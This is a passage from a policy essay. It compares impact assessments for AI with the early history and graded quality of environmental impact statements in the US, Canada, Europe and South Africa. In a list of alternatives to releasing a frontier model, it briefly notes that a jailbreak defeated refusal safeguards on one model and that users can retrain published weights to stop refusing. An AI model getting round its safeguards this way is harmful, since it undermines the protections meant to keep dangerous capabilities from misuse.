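Ball set the frontier-safety bills aside, and his reasoning mostly doesn't apply to them. A developer doesn't need to know a model's purpose to ask whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer can also experiment with the model for weeks before release, so it doesn't face the dentist's dilemma. And the burden falls on a few large companies, not on the hundreds of thousands of businesses Ball was worried about.

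One of his questions, how a non-expert can assess an expert's work, does apply to developers. This gets harder as models improve, because a company may struggle to find people who can judge whether a model's advice on virology is right. Developers also still have to guess at behaviour after release. They can test whether a model can help with an attack, but the likelihood of an attack depends on who tries, what other tools they have and whether they find methods that the testers missed. A catastrophic-risk assessment can therefore give fairly solid evidence about a model's capabilities but much weaker estimates of how likely an attack is.

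The objection is strongest against a law requiring developers to assess ordinary harms in every use. OpenAI can't calculate a selection rate for an employer it doesn't know about. But it could test whether its model rates the same CV differently under different names and share the results, which would help the employer assess its own hiring process. So it makes sense for developers to assess catastrophic risks and the model's general tendencies, and for businesses using the model to assess established uses with serious consequences.

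### The record of algorithmic impact assessments

Governments have some experience with assessing particular uses. In a proposal for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, adapted the environmental process to software that public agencies use to make decisions. An agency would do five things:

1. assess its existing and proposed systems for bias and other harms;
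2. give outside researchers a way to examine them over time;
3. publish its definition of an "automated decision system", a list of its systems and its assessments before acquiring a new one;
4. invite public comments;
5. let people challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

The proposal would cover an agency's systems regardless of how it obtained them. The data company Palantir had given its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. The proposal largely avoids Ball's problem because an agency adopts such a system for a known job. But each agency would write its own definition of an automated decision system, and a narrow definition could exclude many systems.

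The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before putting an automated decision system into production, and to update it when the system's functions or scope change. Whether this requirement applies depends on how the system is used. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* links it to administrative decisions, so a chatbot that only drafts emails would normally not be covered.

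The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire for departments, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers place a project in one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as those for peer review and human involvement. If a project earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score; with fewer, there is no deduction. For example, a project that scores 90 of the 169 possible risk points (53%) is in Level III, "high impact", but the deduction would lower its score to 76.5 points (45%) and move it to Level II.

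The scoring makes projects easy to compare, but it has a serious flaw. Under the instructions, staff who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On risk questions, a department that knows little about its system can therefore get a lower risk level than one that has investigated its system properly. This would be a particular problem for a general-purpose model, because a department is likely to have many unanswered questions about it.

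Mehta and colleagues examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. They found yes-or-no answers with no room to elaborate, and little about the design choices that might cause harm. They thought the process might be mainly a "bureaucratic rubber stamp". They examined only one assessment, and the Treasury Board has since revised the questionnaire, but the criticism fits a form that gives points for having a procedure without testing whether the procedure works.

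Canadian government departments were slow to comply. The Globe and Mail found early on that they had submitted only one assessment, which the Treasury Board itself had written, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that the public register held 18 assessments by April 2024. In November 2025 the government published a broader list of its AI systems, with over 400 entries from 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

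These figures don't give a compliance rate, because many of the 400 systems are experiments or don't help to make administrative decisions. Scassa says that only some of the assessments are on the government's portal, and she recommends that the new register link to them, which could make the rate easier to work out. Nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, so they provide little evidence of how most departments perform.

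### Do the forms help people find harms?

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, studied how completing an assessment affects the people who do it. They randomly assigned 38 students in a university course on AI ethics to teams of three or four. The students played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Each team had one 80-minute class to complete a template from Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US government's council of chief information officers. Half the teams assessed a video chatbot for screening job candidates, and the others assessed a video chatbot whose users could decide what to use it for.

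The students answered questionnaires before and after. Half of them changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for the product. On a five-point scale, their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. More students suggested specific precautions afterwards. Some also raised effects on people who would never use the product, such as job losses, which none had listed before.

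The templates influenced which harms the students noticed. Five students added stereotyping to their main concerns, and all five had used Microsoft's template. Several who used the American template, the only one with a question about children, began to worry about them. This suggests that assessors tend to find the harms that a form names. A law that lists only a few risks would probably draw more attention to those risks and not much to others.

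With all three templates, students assessing the general-purpose chatbot reported that parts of the form didn't apply. Complaints were most common with the Canadian template, which has a section on the decision the system will support. One student wrote that the template didn't separate the scope of the project from its "potential applications". Johnson and Heidari expected this difficulty and conclude that general-purpose systems may need assessments designed for them. Their result supports Ball's argument as it applies to the forms that existed in 2023, but it doesn't show that a better form is impossible.

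The study was small, and Johnson and Heidari ran no tests of statistical significance. It also had no comparison group that discussed the product without a template, so some of the change may have come from spending most of a class talking about risks. It measured the students' opinions, not whether their completed assessments were accurate or thorough.

### Recent evidence on compliance

The scope of an assessment is easy to define for AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and write notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) found that five of the province's 20 approved suppliers of scribes had not submitted the required assessments of security threats and privacy. These assessments counted for 2% of a bidder's score, the accuracy of the notes for 4%, and having a presence in Ontario for 30%. No criterion at the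 scoring stage had a minimum mark. In tests, all 20 systems made errors, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.

The auditor also examined a system that uses facial recognition to verify people's identities online. In its own 2022 report, the supplier called its test group of 214 people "too small", but the ministry didn't challenge it. Both cases suggest that, even for narrow systems, assessments work only if the purchaser reads them and is willing to reject a supplier.

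Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a general-purpose tool, was the only generative AI site that Ontario had approved for its staff, but it accounted for just 6% of their use of such sites between April and August 2025. Even an excellent assessment of Copilot would not have covered the other 94%.

The US federal government also bases its assessment requirement on how AI is used. In 2025 its budget office, OMB, told agencies to apply minimum risk practices, including impact assessments, to "high-impact" AI, which the National Law Review defines as systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the system. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and reported that some, including NASA and the Labor Department,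 had met the requirements, while a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

Other agencies had reclassified some of their systems. This may have been a legitimate correction, but reclassifying is also an easy way to avoid a duty that depends on how an agency describes its own use. Outsiders can't always check. The Labor Department, for example, keeps its assessment forms in what it calls a "secure repository", according to FedScoop. For certain widely used commercial AI, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has agencies report consolidated information in addition to their inventory of individual uses. This saves them from listing every email a chatbot drafts, but it could also hide an occasional important use.

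### Alternatives to a full release

An assessment is more useful if it compares the proposal with an alternative. San José, California, switched to an alternative after it began a trial of cameras on a city vehicle that recognized potholes, tents, vehicles that people were living in, and other objects. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe how residents told their assessment team that the city might use the system to punish homeless people. After the Guardian published an article about the trial and the public reacted angrily, the city stopped targeting tents and lived-in vehicles and concentrated on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

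Young and Kneese give the press most of the credit for the change. This is believable because they were involved in the assessment and had little reason to play down its influence. The assessment did help identify what the city should do instead.

NEPA requires agencies to describe feasible alternatives, although they have often done this part badly. For a frontier model there are at least four alternatives to an immediate, unrestricted release. A model that is very good at finding software flaws shows what an assessor would have to predict for each:

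- **No release.** The developer keeps the model to itself. The risk doesn't fall to zero, because employees may still use the model, thieves may steal it and a competitor may release something similar. The public also loses the benefits.
- **Delayed release.** A delay helps only if someone uses the time, for example to repair the flaws that the model has found. The assessment would need to say what has to happen before the release, or the same risk will simply arrive later.
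- **Limited access.** The developer offers the model to selected users, such as security teams at banks and hospitals. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 was a version of this. The assessor would have to judge how well the company checks those users and whether they might misuse the model or let others in.
- **Release with a capability withheld.** Everyone gets the model, but it refuses to write working attacks. This depends on the safeguards holding, and a jailbreak can defeat them, as happened with Anthropic's Fable. It may also prevent honest security researchers from testing their own systems.

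A developer can combine these options, starting with limited access and widening it as evidence comes in. This works only until the developer publishes the weights, after which users can train the model to stop refusing requests. An assessment should therefore treat publishing the weights as a separate decision, similar to the irreversible commitments that NEPA requires agencies to identify.

Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to make all their disclosures before finalizing a decision to use a system, so the public could still argue about "where – or if" its use was acceptable. A company that publishes its model report on release day can use a comparison of alternatives only to explain a choice it has already made. The three state laws don't require a comparison, and a developer can give the EU the justification its code requires without explaining why a more limited release would have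 been worse.

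## The first decade of environmental impact statements in the United States

NEPA left federal agencies to work out what made an impact statement adequate, much as California's law leaves AI developers to write their own safety frameworks. The first statements were poor. Over the next nine years, judges and the Council on Environmental Quality, which NEPA created, told agencies in growing detail what the statements should cover, when to write them and whom to consult.

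### What Congress wrote

A single clause, section 102(2)(C), required the responsible official to write "a detailed statement" for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment", which included private projects that needed a federal permit. The statement had to cover five subjects, including the environmental impact, unavoidable harms and alternatives. The official had to make it available, with other agencies' comments, to the President, the council and the public.

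Congress didn't define "major", "significantly" or "detailed". It didn't specify when in a project's planning the agency should write the statement, whether a company seeking a permit could write it instead, or how to forecast the effects. It set no minimum period for comments, gave nobody the power to reject a bad statement, and didn't mention the courts.

Some of this was deliberate. Andrews writes in *NEPA in Practice* (1976) that the law left implementation to each agency's initiative. But Congress also spent little time on the bill. The Senate held one day of hearings and passed it by voice vote, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA* (1972). Supporters had worried that a declaration of environmental policy would be empty without some way to make agencies act on it, which the impact statement was meant to provide. They pointed to an oil well that blew out off Santa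 Barbara in early 1969, after the government had given assurances about its precautions. Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist who advised the Senate committee on the drafting, later wrote in *Is NEPA Inherently Self-Defeating?* (1979) that many people wanted action but "had no clear idea of how to get it".

The Council on Environmental Quality's *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1974) describes how agencies responded to NEPA in the months before the first major lawsuit. Most claimed that it didn't apply to them, or at least not to most of their programmes. If it did apply, they thought their administrative staff could just add a statement when a project came up for final approval.

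### Eight pages, then nine volumes

That lawsuit concerned the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, which would carry hot oil almost 800 miles from Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's north coast, to the port of Valdez. In spring 1970 the Interior Department was ready to issue permits. Jim Moorman, a lawyer for three environmental groups, asked the department for its detailed statement and received eight pages, according to Eye on the Arctic's *What environmentalists won by losing the Trans-Alaska Pipeline battle* (2017). The page count comes from Moorman, who opposed the project, but he had kept the document and looked through it during the interview.

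Moorman's clients sued, and on 23 April 1970 a federal judge barred the department from issuing permits for the pipeline or a road to build it. The case made agencies take NEPA seriously, but the order, as the Environmental Law Reporter (1970) printed it, also relied on the Mineral Leasing Act of 1920. That law limited the right-of-way to 25 feet on either side of the pipe, and the builders needed at least 100 feet in total. Commentators tended to overlook this second ground, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Alaskan Oil Pipeline Now Up to Congress*.

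The department published its final statement in March 1972, in nine volumes, though the plaintiffs called it a six-volume statement in their appeal, *Wilderness Society v. Morton*. By either count, it was much longer than the original and had a different kind of content.

*Environmental Impact Analysis*, a US Geological Survey circular by Brew, explains how the Interior Department produced its impact statement for the trans-Alaska pipeline. A task force drew experts from twelve federal bodies, including the Coast Guard and the National Park Service. Each expert predicted the effects in one field, such as water, wildlife or the Alaskan Native community, and circulated drafts to the others, because a change in one field could cause a change in another. They separated unavoidable effects from "threatened" ones that might never happen, such as an oil spill after an earthquake. They also covered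 the oil field, the tankers and a gas pipeline that nobody had formally proposed yet.

Some of the forecasts were specific enough to check later. The analysts predicted that noise and habitat damage could drive many species out of an area of about 60 square miles, and that a plant treating the tankers' ballast water would release an estimated 2.4 to 26 barrels of oil a day into the sea at Valdez. Predicting what this oil would do to the salmon was much harder, because the analysts needed to know where the currents would carry it and how different hydrocarbons affect fish at each stage of life. Brew calls the lack of such information the greatest problem in the analysis. Where they had too little, the analysts wrote that they couldn't make a rigorous prediction.

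The task force also compared other routes. Brew concludes that a single overland corridor for oil and gas that avoided earthquake zones would do the least environmental harm, and that the Canadian routes fit this description. The government chose the Alaskan route anyway. Brew considers the analysis rigorous and independent, but he was judging his own department's work. He admits that Interior's policymakers decided they had enough environmental information before anyone had compiled it.

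Several thousand people testified at hearings or sent comments, mostly against the pipeline. Over the same period, engineers gave up on simply burying a hot pipe in frozen ground. They designed raised and insulated sections, and put some on sliders so the pipe could move in an earthquake. Eye on the Arctic says the companies might have built a good pipeline without NEPA, but that the law forced them to prove it would be good.

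The statement was also long for legal reasons. In 1971 Ted Stevens, a senator from Alaska, told voters that it had to be complete enough "to withstand any legal attack". A department writing to withstand lawsuits will include material of little use to anyone deciding whether to build.

In August 1972 the district court held that the final statement met all of NEPA's requirements. The appeals court blocked the pipeline again in 1973 over the width of its right-of-way, without ruling on the statement. Congress then ended the litigation before any higher court had decided whether the nine-volume statement was adequate. The Senate split evenly on an amendment declaring that the project had satisfied NEPA, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favor. Nixon signed the final bill in November 1973, during the Arab oil embargo.

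### The 1972 review

The pipeline was an exceptional project with determined opponents. In November 1972, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a close review of more ordinary statements, *Adequacy of Selected Environmental Impact Statements*. GAO did the review for John Dingell, a congressman who had helped create NEPA.

The auditors chose one statement from each of six agencies, in consultation with the staff of Dingell's subcommittee. They wanted important projects on which other agencies and the public had already commented. Six statements picked this way can't show how common a defect was across the government, but the auditors examined each one thoroughly. They judged it against the five subjects in the act, the council's guidelines and the agency's own rules. They read the records behind it and interviewed the agency that wrote it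 and those that commented on it.

They found that in all six cases the agencies did not adequately discuss or support their predictions, handled other agencies' comments badly, and gave too little attention to alternatives.

The Army Corps of Engineers made two mistakes in predicting how a second powerhouse at Bonneville Dam, on the Columbia River, would affect young fish. The powerhouse would send more of them through turbines on their way to the sea. In its draft, the Corps predicted that their death rate "probably will not change". The Oregon Fish Commission replied that turbines of this type killed many times more fish than the spillway did. The Corps then predicted that the death rate would rise to a maximum of 11%, with half of the rise caused by predators eating disoriented fish. But when the auditors checked the supporting documents, they found that the 11% did not include deaths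 from predators. Studies at another dam had found death rates as high as 30% from turbines and predators together. The first mistake was obvious enough for an outside commenter to correct, but finding the second required access to the Corps' files.

The Soil Conservation Service planned 47 small lakes and six reservoirs on the Whitewater River in Indiana and Ohio. When the Environmental Protection Agency warned about pollution from extra visitors, the service added a sentence about it to its impact statement without doing a study. The service also wrote that the city of Richmond needed more stream flow to dilute its sewage, but didn't say how much more. A survey it had used for other purposes estimated the need at about 45 cubic feet per second, while the river could reliably supply only 2. The service also didn't mention that the project would displace about 136 people, which its own officials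 agreed was a serious omission.

Both agencies had treated the alternatives as a formality. The service listed several and rejected most because none could meet every project goal alone. It never considered combining them, although the Corps was already building a large reservoir with recreation facilities nearby. For Bonneville, the Corps wrote that "a comparison" of costs and benefits favoured its plan. When the auditors asked for the data, the Corps said that its officials had made no formal comparison and that the statement reflected their professional opinion.

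Some statements also came too late. The housing department decided to offer a financial guarantee to the developer of Riverton, a new town in New York State, before finishing its statement on the town. The Soil Conservation Service sent out its draft plan two months before it had a draft statement, and didn't announce the draft to the public.

GAO nevertheless concluded that the agencies "were definitely concerned" about the environment. If so, weak methods and habit caused the defects more than indifference did. The auditors discussed their findings with agency officials but, to save time, didn't get the departments' formal comments.

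### Calvert Cliffs and the lawsuits

By the time of that review, the courts had forced one agency to rebuild its whole process. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, accepted that it had to write impact statements but interpreted the duty narrowly, planning to concentrate on radiation. For other effects, such as hot cooling water discharged into rivers, it would accept a certificate from a state or regional water agency. It also barred environmental issues from any hearing announced before March 1971.

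Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland challenged these rules, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court in Washington threw them out. The commission had to evaluate all the significant environmental effects itself, weigh them against the benefits of each plant and consider alternatives. These duties applied even when nobody contested the licence, and they covered plants under construction that didn't yet have an operating licence. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the court had to keep Congress's purposes from being lost "in the vast hallways of the federal bureaucracy". The ruling addressed two defects: agencies borrowing other people's conclusions, and writing a statement and then ignoring it.

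The commission chose not to appeal, and it now had to do new or expanded reviews for 110 power plants and 10 other nuclear facilities. According to the council's 1974 account, the commission had been spending about half a person-year on each review and now spent two to five. Within four months, about 200 people were working on the reviews, in teams that included ecologists, hydrologists and engineers. The commission also published a guide to the information it expected from applicants, so that they would supply it the first time. By mid-1974 it had cleared the backlog, and the reviews had led to new fish screens, rerouted transmission lines and redesigned cooling systems.

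So an agency can improve its assessments a great deal in three years. But the commission could borrow experienced environmental scientists from three of its own laboratories, an advantage few other agencies could match.

The ruling also shaped what people sued over. Caldwell explains that the court strictly required agencies to produce a statement, while the act's broad environmental goals left them discretion. It was therefore much easier to win a case about a missing or incomplete document than about a bad decision. *The National Environmental Policy Act's First Five Years* (Deutsch, 1975) counts almost 500 federal court cases interpreting the act by the start of 1975. Most NEPA cases alleged that an agency had failed to follow the reporting procedure, according to Lynch, who had defended the government in some of them.

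In these cases, judges gradually filled the gaps in the clause by deciding which projects needed a statement, when the agency had to write it, how thoroughly it had to discuss alternatives and whom it had to consult. They also considered whether applicants could assess their own projects. In a 1972 case brought by Greene County, New York, an appeals court ruled that the Federal Power Commission had to prepare its own statement for a power line rather than rely on the applicant's. In 1975 Congress relaxed this rule to let state agencies write the statements for federally funded programmes they ran, such as highways, provided that a federal official guided the work and evaluated it independently.

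### The council's guidelines

The council had been trying to fill the same gaps with guidelines for all agencies, which President Nixon authorized it to issue in March 1970. It published an interim set that May and a fuller set in April 1971. The fuller set dealt mainly with lateness and secrecy. Each agency had to write its own NEPA procedures and name the officials responsible for statements. It also had to circulate a draft, give other agencies at least 30 days to comment, and discuss their objections in the final version. As far as practicable, it had to wait 90 days after the draft and 30 days after the final statement before acting.

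The council's *Continuing Effort to Improve Agency NEPA Procedures* (1972) reported that nearly all the agencies had at least draft procedures by February 1972. The GAO review later that year suggests that having procedures hadn't made the statements good. The review is an imperfect test of this, because two of the six agencies had circulated their draft statements before the April 1971 guidelines came out. But the Bonneville and Whitewater drafts came after the guidelines and had many of the same faults.

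In May 1972, the council addressed the narrow scope of impact statements by recommending that agencies list the likely impacts of their usual projects and consider effects and options even outside their own control. A third set of guidelines, issued in August 1973, combined the lessons of the main court decisions into one detailed structure. According to Andrews, it also contained the first explicit reminder that statements existed to advance the act's environmental goals and were not an end in themselves.

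Congress hadn't given the council power to issue the guidelines, so courts generally treated them as advice unless an agency had adopted them as its own rules. Agencies' own procedures varied. Andrews cites a 1974 survey by the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, of 65 agencies with published procedures. Eleven had no guidance beyond the council's. Thirty listed the kinds of action that might affect the environment, and twenty listed the kinds of effect to consider.

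Andrews also observes that for several years most agencies' rules covered how to prepare and circulate a statement but included little about what made one good. Even by 1976, most didn't require a statement's writers to identify themselves or to explain their predictions in enough detail for someone else to check. Few encouraged anyone to find out whether earlier predictions had come true. An agency could therefore follow all its own rules and still publish a figure like the Corps' 11%.

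He also thinks the lawsuits led agencies to describe every conceivable feature of the environment, because judges asked whether they had considered every conceivable impact. These descriptions made the serious impacts hard to find and displaced prediction.

### The regulations of 1978

Lateness persisted as well. GAO (1977) found that agencies were still deciding to design or build public works before they had completed the statements. That May, President Carter ordered the council to replace its guidelines with regulations that would bind every federal agency. The council issued them in November 1978, and they took effect in July 1979. They addressed most of the defects that auditors, judges and critics had identified:

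- **Excessive length.** Agencies had to begin with scoping, and a final statement was normally to have fewer than 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually complex proposal.
- **Vague terms.** The council defined "significantly" by a project's setting and the severity of its effects, and listed factors for judging severity, such as risks to public health and scientific uncertainty.
- **Token alternatives.** Agencies had to compare the options, including doing nothing, and briefly explain why they had eliminated others.
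- **Unsupported predictions.** They had to identify their methods and sources and list the people who had prepared the statement. If important information was missing and they couldn't get it, they had to admit this and analyse the worst case.
- **Neglected comments.** They had to respond to criticism by changing the analysis or explaining why they hadn't.
- **Decisions made too early.** Until it had issued a public record of its decision, an agency couldn't take steps that would harm the environment or limit its choice of alternatives.

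The council withdrew these government-wide rules in 2025. The rules did much less to make agencies check their predictions afterwards. Agencies had to carry out the mitigation they had promised, but monitoring was mostly optional.

Binding regulations took effect nine and a half years after the act, largely because the council had lacked clear authority to write them. New York's AI office has rule-making power in its founding statute, so it needn't repeat that delay. It will still have to find out what the common defects are, and the council had thousands of statements and hundreds of court decisions to learn from.

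### What people thought at the time

The council gave the most favourable account of these years in its 1974 annual report, which the *Environmental Law Reporter* reprinted in 1975. The council described three stages, in which agencies first became aware of NEPA, then went through an uncertain transition, and then began to make environmental analysis a normal part of their work. Its best example was the Forest Service, which managed 187 million acres. The service had previously made decisions about logging, grazing, mining and recreation largely separately. It now planned these uses together for each area, did some environmental analysis for virtually every action, and invited local people to suggest alternatives early.

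In its 1972 report, the council had also listed projects that agencies had changed or dropped. Road builders moved a Georgia interstate away from a lake after a detailed statement showed the harm the original route would do. A developer near Chicago agreed to change its plans after a draft statement showed that they would destroy a rare hardwood forest.

The council was partly judging its own work, and it chose the examples. The Forest Service was also an easy case because it had already been surveying the effects of major timber contracts before NEPA. But the council admitted that some forest staff were still reluctant to involve the public and that many agencies hadn't finished adapting.

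Andrews, who was more critical, agreed with much of this. By his count, agencies had written about 6,000 statements. He thought the requirement had made officials at every level ask about the consequences of their actions, and had made agencies talk to each other much earlier. He also thought agencies had improved many designs and moved some projects to better sites. But he saw little change in the government's enthusiasm for dams, highways and nuclear plants, and judged NEPA far more successful as an administrative reform than as environmental policy.

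Dingell wondered whether the law was producing a class of professional statement writers with "a medieval exorcist approach to the environment", who set out certain facts in certain forms regardless of the truth. An environmental lawyer complained that the statements wasted huge amounts of time and money, and that agencies often wrote them after making the basic decisions. Gray (1979), in *NEPA*, quotes both and adds that no court had yet stopped a project because the agency's decision was wrong in light of its own statement. In 1974 an appeals court upheld the statement for the Teton Dam in Idaho, calling NEPA "essentially a procedural statute". The dam collapsed in June 1976, killing eleven people.

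Caldwell replied to the critics, accepting that some statements were bloated and others too thin. He attributed this to agencies learning a new task without knowing what the courts would require. He denied that paperwork had replaced environmental protection, citing agencies' 1975 testimony to Congress. This is weak evidence, since the agencies were describing their own performance and Caldwell was defending a law he had helped to draft. But he also called for research into whether agencies had kept the commitments in their statements, since neither side had established whether they had.

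## Whether the graded quality of impact statements rose

People who argued about NEPA in the 1970s relied mostly on examples and on agencies' accounts of their own work. To find out whether impact statements get better, someone has to grade many of them, from different years, against the same criteria. EPA started grading American drafts in 1971, and researchers in Manchester published a method for British statements in 1990. European statements improved quickly in the first years after they became compulsory, but American ratings fell over more than two decades.

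### The Manchester package

Britain began requiring environmental statements in 1988 to comply with the European directive, and local planners had to judge a new kind of document. In 1989, Raymond Colley developed a method for grading the statements for his master's dissertation at the University of Manchester, and he and Norman Lee published a version in 1990. *Reviewing the Quality of Environmental Statements and Environmental Appraisals* (Lee, Colley and colleagues, 1999) reprints it with instructions.

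The reviewer starts with narrow questions and works up to broad ones. The lowest level consists of sub-categories, each covering a specific task. The reviewer grades these, uses the results to grade the categories above them, and then grades four areas:

1. the description of the development, its surroundings and the baseline (the state of the environment before anyone builds);
2. the identification and evaluation of key impacts;
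3. alternatives and mitigation;
4. the communication of results.

Finally, the reviewer grades the whole statement. Grades run from A, for tasks done well with nothing important missing, to F, for important tasks done badly or not at all. Most studies report the share of statements that got at least a C, which means "just satisfactory". A D means "just unsatisfactory", so a fairly small improvement can raise a statement from a D to a C.

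Lee and Colley chose letters instead of numbers to discourage reviewers from averaging. A statement with an A for description, an A for presentation, a B for alternatives and an F for analysis of impacts would average between B and C, but a reviewer can fail the whole statement because analysing impacts is its main purpose.

Two people should grade each statement separately and then try to resolve their differences. Lee and colleagues estimate that grading a 50-page statement takes three hours. They report that reviewers agreed substantially, particularly on the higher-level grades, but give no figure. They were also assessing their own method.

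Reviewers need a basic knowledge of assessment methods but don't have to be ecologists or engineers. Under the instructions, they should look for omissions, unsuitable methods, biased data and conclusions without reasons, but should not try to refute a statement's findings. They pass a topic if a decision-maker could make an informed decision without further advice. The package therefore tests the quality of the document, not the accuracy of its predictions. For example, the Corps' Bonneville forecast left out predator deaths that GAO found in the agency's files. A reviewer using the Manchester package would probably have missed that omission.

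### EPA's ratings

EPA's duty to comment on other agencies' drafts dates from December 1970, and the agency soon began to grade the drafts as well.

EPA was already grading impact statements before 1984. Healy (1973), in *The Environmental Protection Agency's Duty to Oversee NEPA's Implementation*, describes two early versions of the scale, the first published in the Federal Register on 1 November 1971, and counts the grades that EPA gave under each. Two other sources date the start of the grading to 1984. One is *EPA Clouds Transparency for Environmental Impact Statements*, from the environmental advocacy group NRDC, and the other is *Changes to EPA's Environmental Review Rating Process* (2018), a letter from the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA employees. Their date is that of an EPA manual, *Policy and Procedures for the Review of Federal Actions Impacting the Environment*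 (1984), which set out the version of the scale that EPA used until the grading ended.

| Start | Grades for the project's effects | Grades for the draft's adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| November 1971 | One scale for both: I (general agreement), II (inadequate information), III (major changes necessary), IV (unsatisfactory) | Same scale |
| November 1972 | LO (lack of objection), ER (environmental reservations), EU (environmentally unsatisfactory) | 1 (adequate), 2 (insufficient information), 3 (inadequate) |
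| October 1984 | LO (lack of objections), EC (environmental concerns), EO (environmental objections), EU (environmentally unsatisfactory) | 1, 2 or 3 as before, but no number for a draft rated LO |

The split into two scales in 1972 was an improvement. Under the first system, a draft that lacked information and described a harmful project had to go into one category or another. Afterwards, EPA could say that an agency had described a terrible plan honestly and thoroughly, and that draft would get "EU-1" under the definitions in EPA's *Environmental Impact Statement Rating System Criteria*. A "3" meant that the agency should revise the draft and publish it for comment again.

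EPA's ten regional offices did most of the grading. Headquarters checked their work when an office wanted to give an EU or a 3, the two harshest grades. EPA did not grade final statements, but it could comment on them.

EPA associate administrator Brittany Bolen ended the grading in a memorandum on 22 October 2018, nearly 47 years after it began. According to the Environmental Protection Network's summary, Bolen argued that agencies had become more sophisticated, that their drafts had improved, and that they found EPA's comments more helpful than its grades. Bolen also mentioned a perception that EPA applied the grades inconsistently. The network's former EPA employees replied that a bad grade was useful because it got the attention of senior officials, and that agencies had cooperated early to avoid one. They also asked for evidence for EPA's assertions, including the claim that drafts had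 improved. EPA could have tested that claim against decades of its own ratings. The published research on those ratings, which stops in 2004, found no such improvement.

### Europe's early improvement

Lee and Brown used the Manchester package to grade some of the first British impact statements, from 1988/89, and found about two thirds unsatisfactory. Wood and Jones got very similar results from a different sample. The unsatisfactory share fell to about two fifths among statements from 1990/91.

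Ireland started even lower than Britain but caught up. Lee and Dancey found that by 1991/92 about 60% of the statements in each country were satisfactory. Britain's share had been roughly the same the year before, so most of its gain seems to have come within about two years. Lee and colleagues describe the further British improvement by 1994–96 as relatively modest.

The broadest European study, Barker and Wood's *An evaluation of EIA system performance in eight EU countries* (1999), covered the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Belgium, Denmark, Greece, Ireland and Portugal. The share of satisfactory reports rose from 50% in 1990–91 to 71% in 1994–96. A European Commission evaluation from 1996 has the same countries, periods and percentages, so the two almost certainly present the same results and should be counted once.

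Lee and colleagues summarize these studies without giving the number of statements in each. This matters because a few unusually good documents can greatly change the results from a small sample. If the samples were random, a rise from 50% to 71% would be statistically significant at the 5% level with about 40 statements in each period. The larger British change would need about 25 in each period. But 40 statements spread over eight countries is only five per country, and we could learn almost nothing about Greece or Denmark separately from so few. Lee and colleagues attribute some differences between countries to sample sizes.

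Grading against criteria other than the Manchester package also supports the British result. In *EIA-Learning from Experience*, Glasson, Therivel and colleagues (1997) graded what they call a large sample of British statements against several sets of criteria, including the minimum legal requirements, a European framework and their own university's criteria. They also surveyed planning officers, developers, consultants and others who had worked on a smaller set of projects. They concluded that quality had improved and that people had learned from experience, though problems remained.

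The agreement between methods is only partly reassuring, because their criteria overlap a good deal and by 1990 anyone could read the Manchester criteria before writing a statement. Lee and colleagues recommend that developers use the package on their own drafts. A consultant who does this will probably fix real omissions, but will also learn which headings a grader looks for. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better compliance with a checklist rather than better analysis.

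Barker and Wood also looked at whether the assessments had changed the projects. Several had, but there was no apparent trend in the number or importance of the changes over the years in which the reports improved. This is probably the most awkward European finding for anyone who supports assessments mainly because of their effect on decisions. One possible explanation is that developers who expected an assessment fixed the worst problems before there was a design to modify, but testing this would take a different kind of study.

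All eight countries had also changed their assessment procedures, and Barker and Wood thought these changes had improved practice or would do so. Because the rules changed while people were gaining experience, comparing two periods can't show how much each contributed to the improvement in the reports.

### South Africa's changes of rules

South Africa replaced its assessment rules several times, which makes it possible to compare reports written under successive versions. The results are mixed.

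Tilakram (2018), in *Environmental Impact Assessments*, used an adapted version of the Manchester package to grade 26 reports from Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg. The 10 reports that developers submitted under the 2014 rules were better overall than the 16 submitted under the 2010 rules. Tilakram thinks the most influential change was a set of appendices that spelled out the contents of scoping reports, impact reports, management plans and specialist studies.

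People plausibly write more complete reports when the law specifies what to include. But there were only ten newer reports, so each accounts for ten percentage points, and the study was a master's project covering one province. Reports also earn credit under the Manchester package for many things the appendices require, so some improvement would follow almost automatically once report writers obeyed the appendices.

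An earlier rule change had no such benefit, although the government had intended it to make assessment more effective. Tilakram describes a 2013 study by Sandham and colleagues that compared reports under the 2006 rules with reports under the 1997 rules. It found that some aspects had improved but overall quality had slightly decreased.

One possible reason is that the 2006 rules created a shorter "basic assessment" for some activities. If simple projects moved into that category, the remaining full reports would have covered harder projects, and their average grade could fall even if everyone worked just as well as before. This explanation is a guess, but changes in the mix of projects are a problem for any long series of grades, including the American one.

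### America's falling grades

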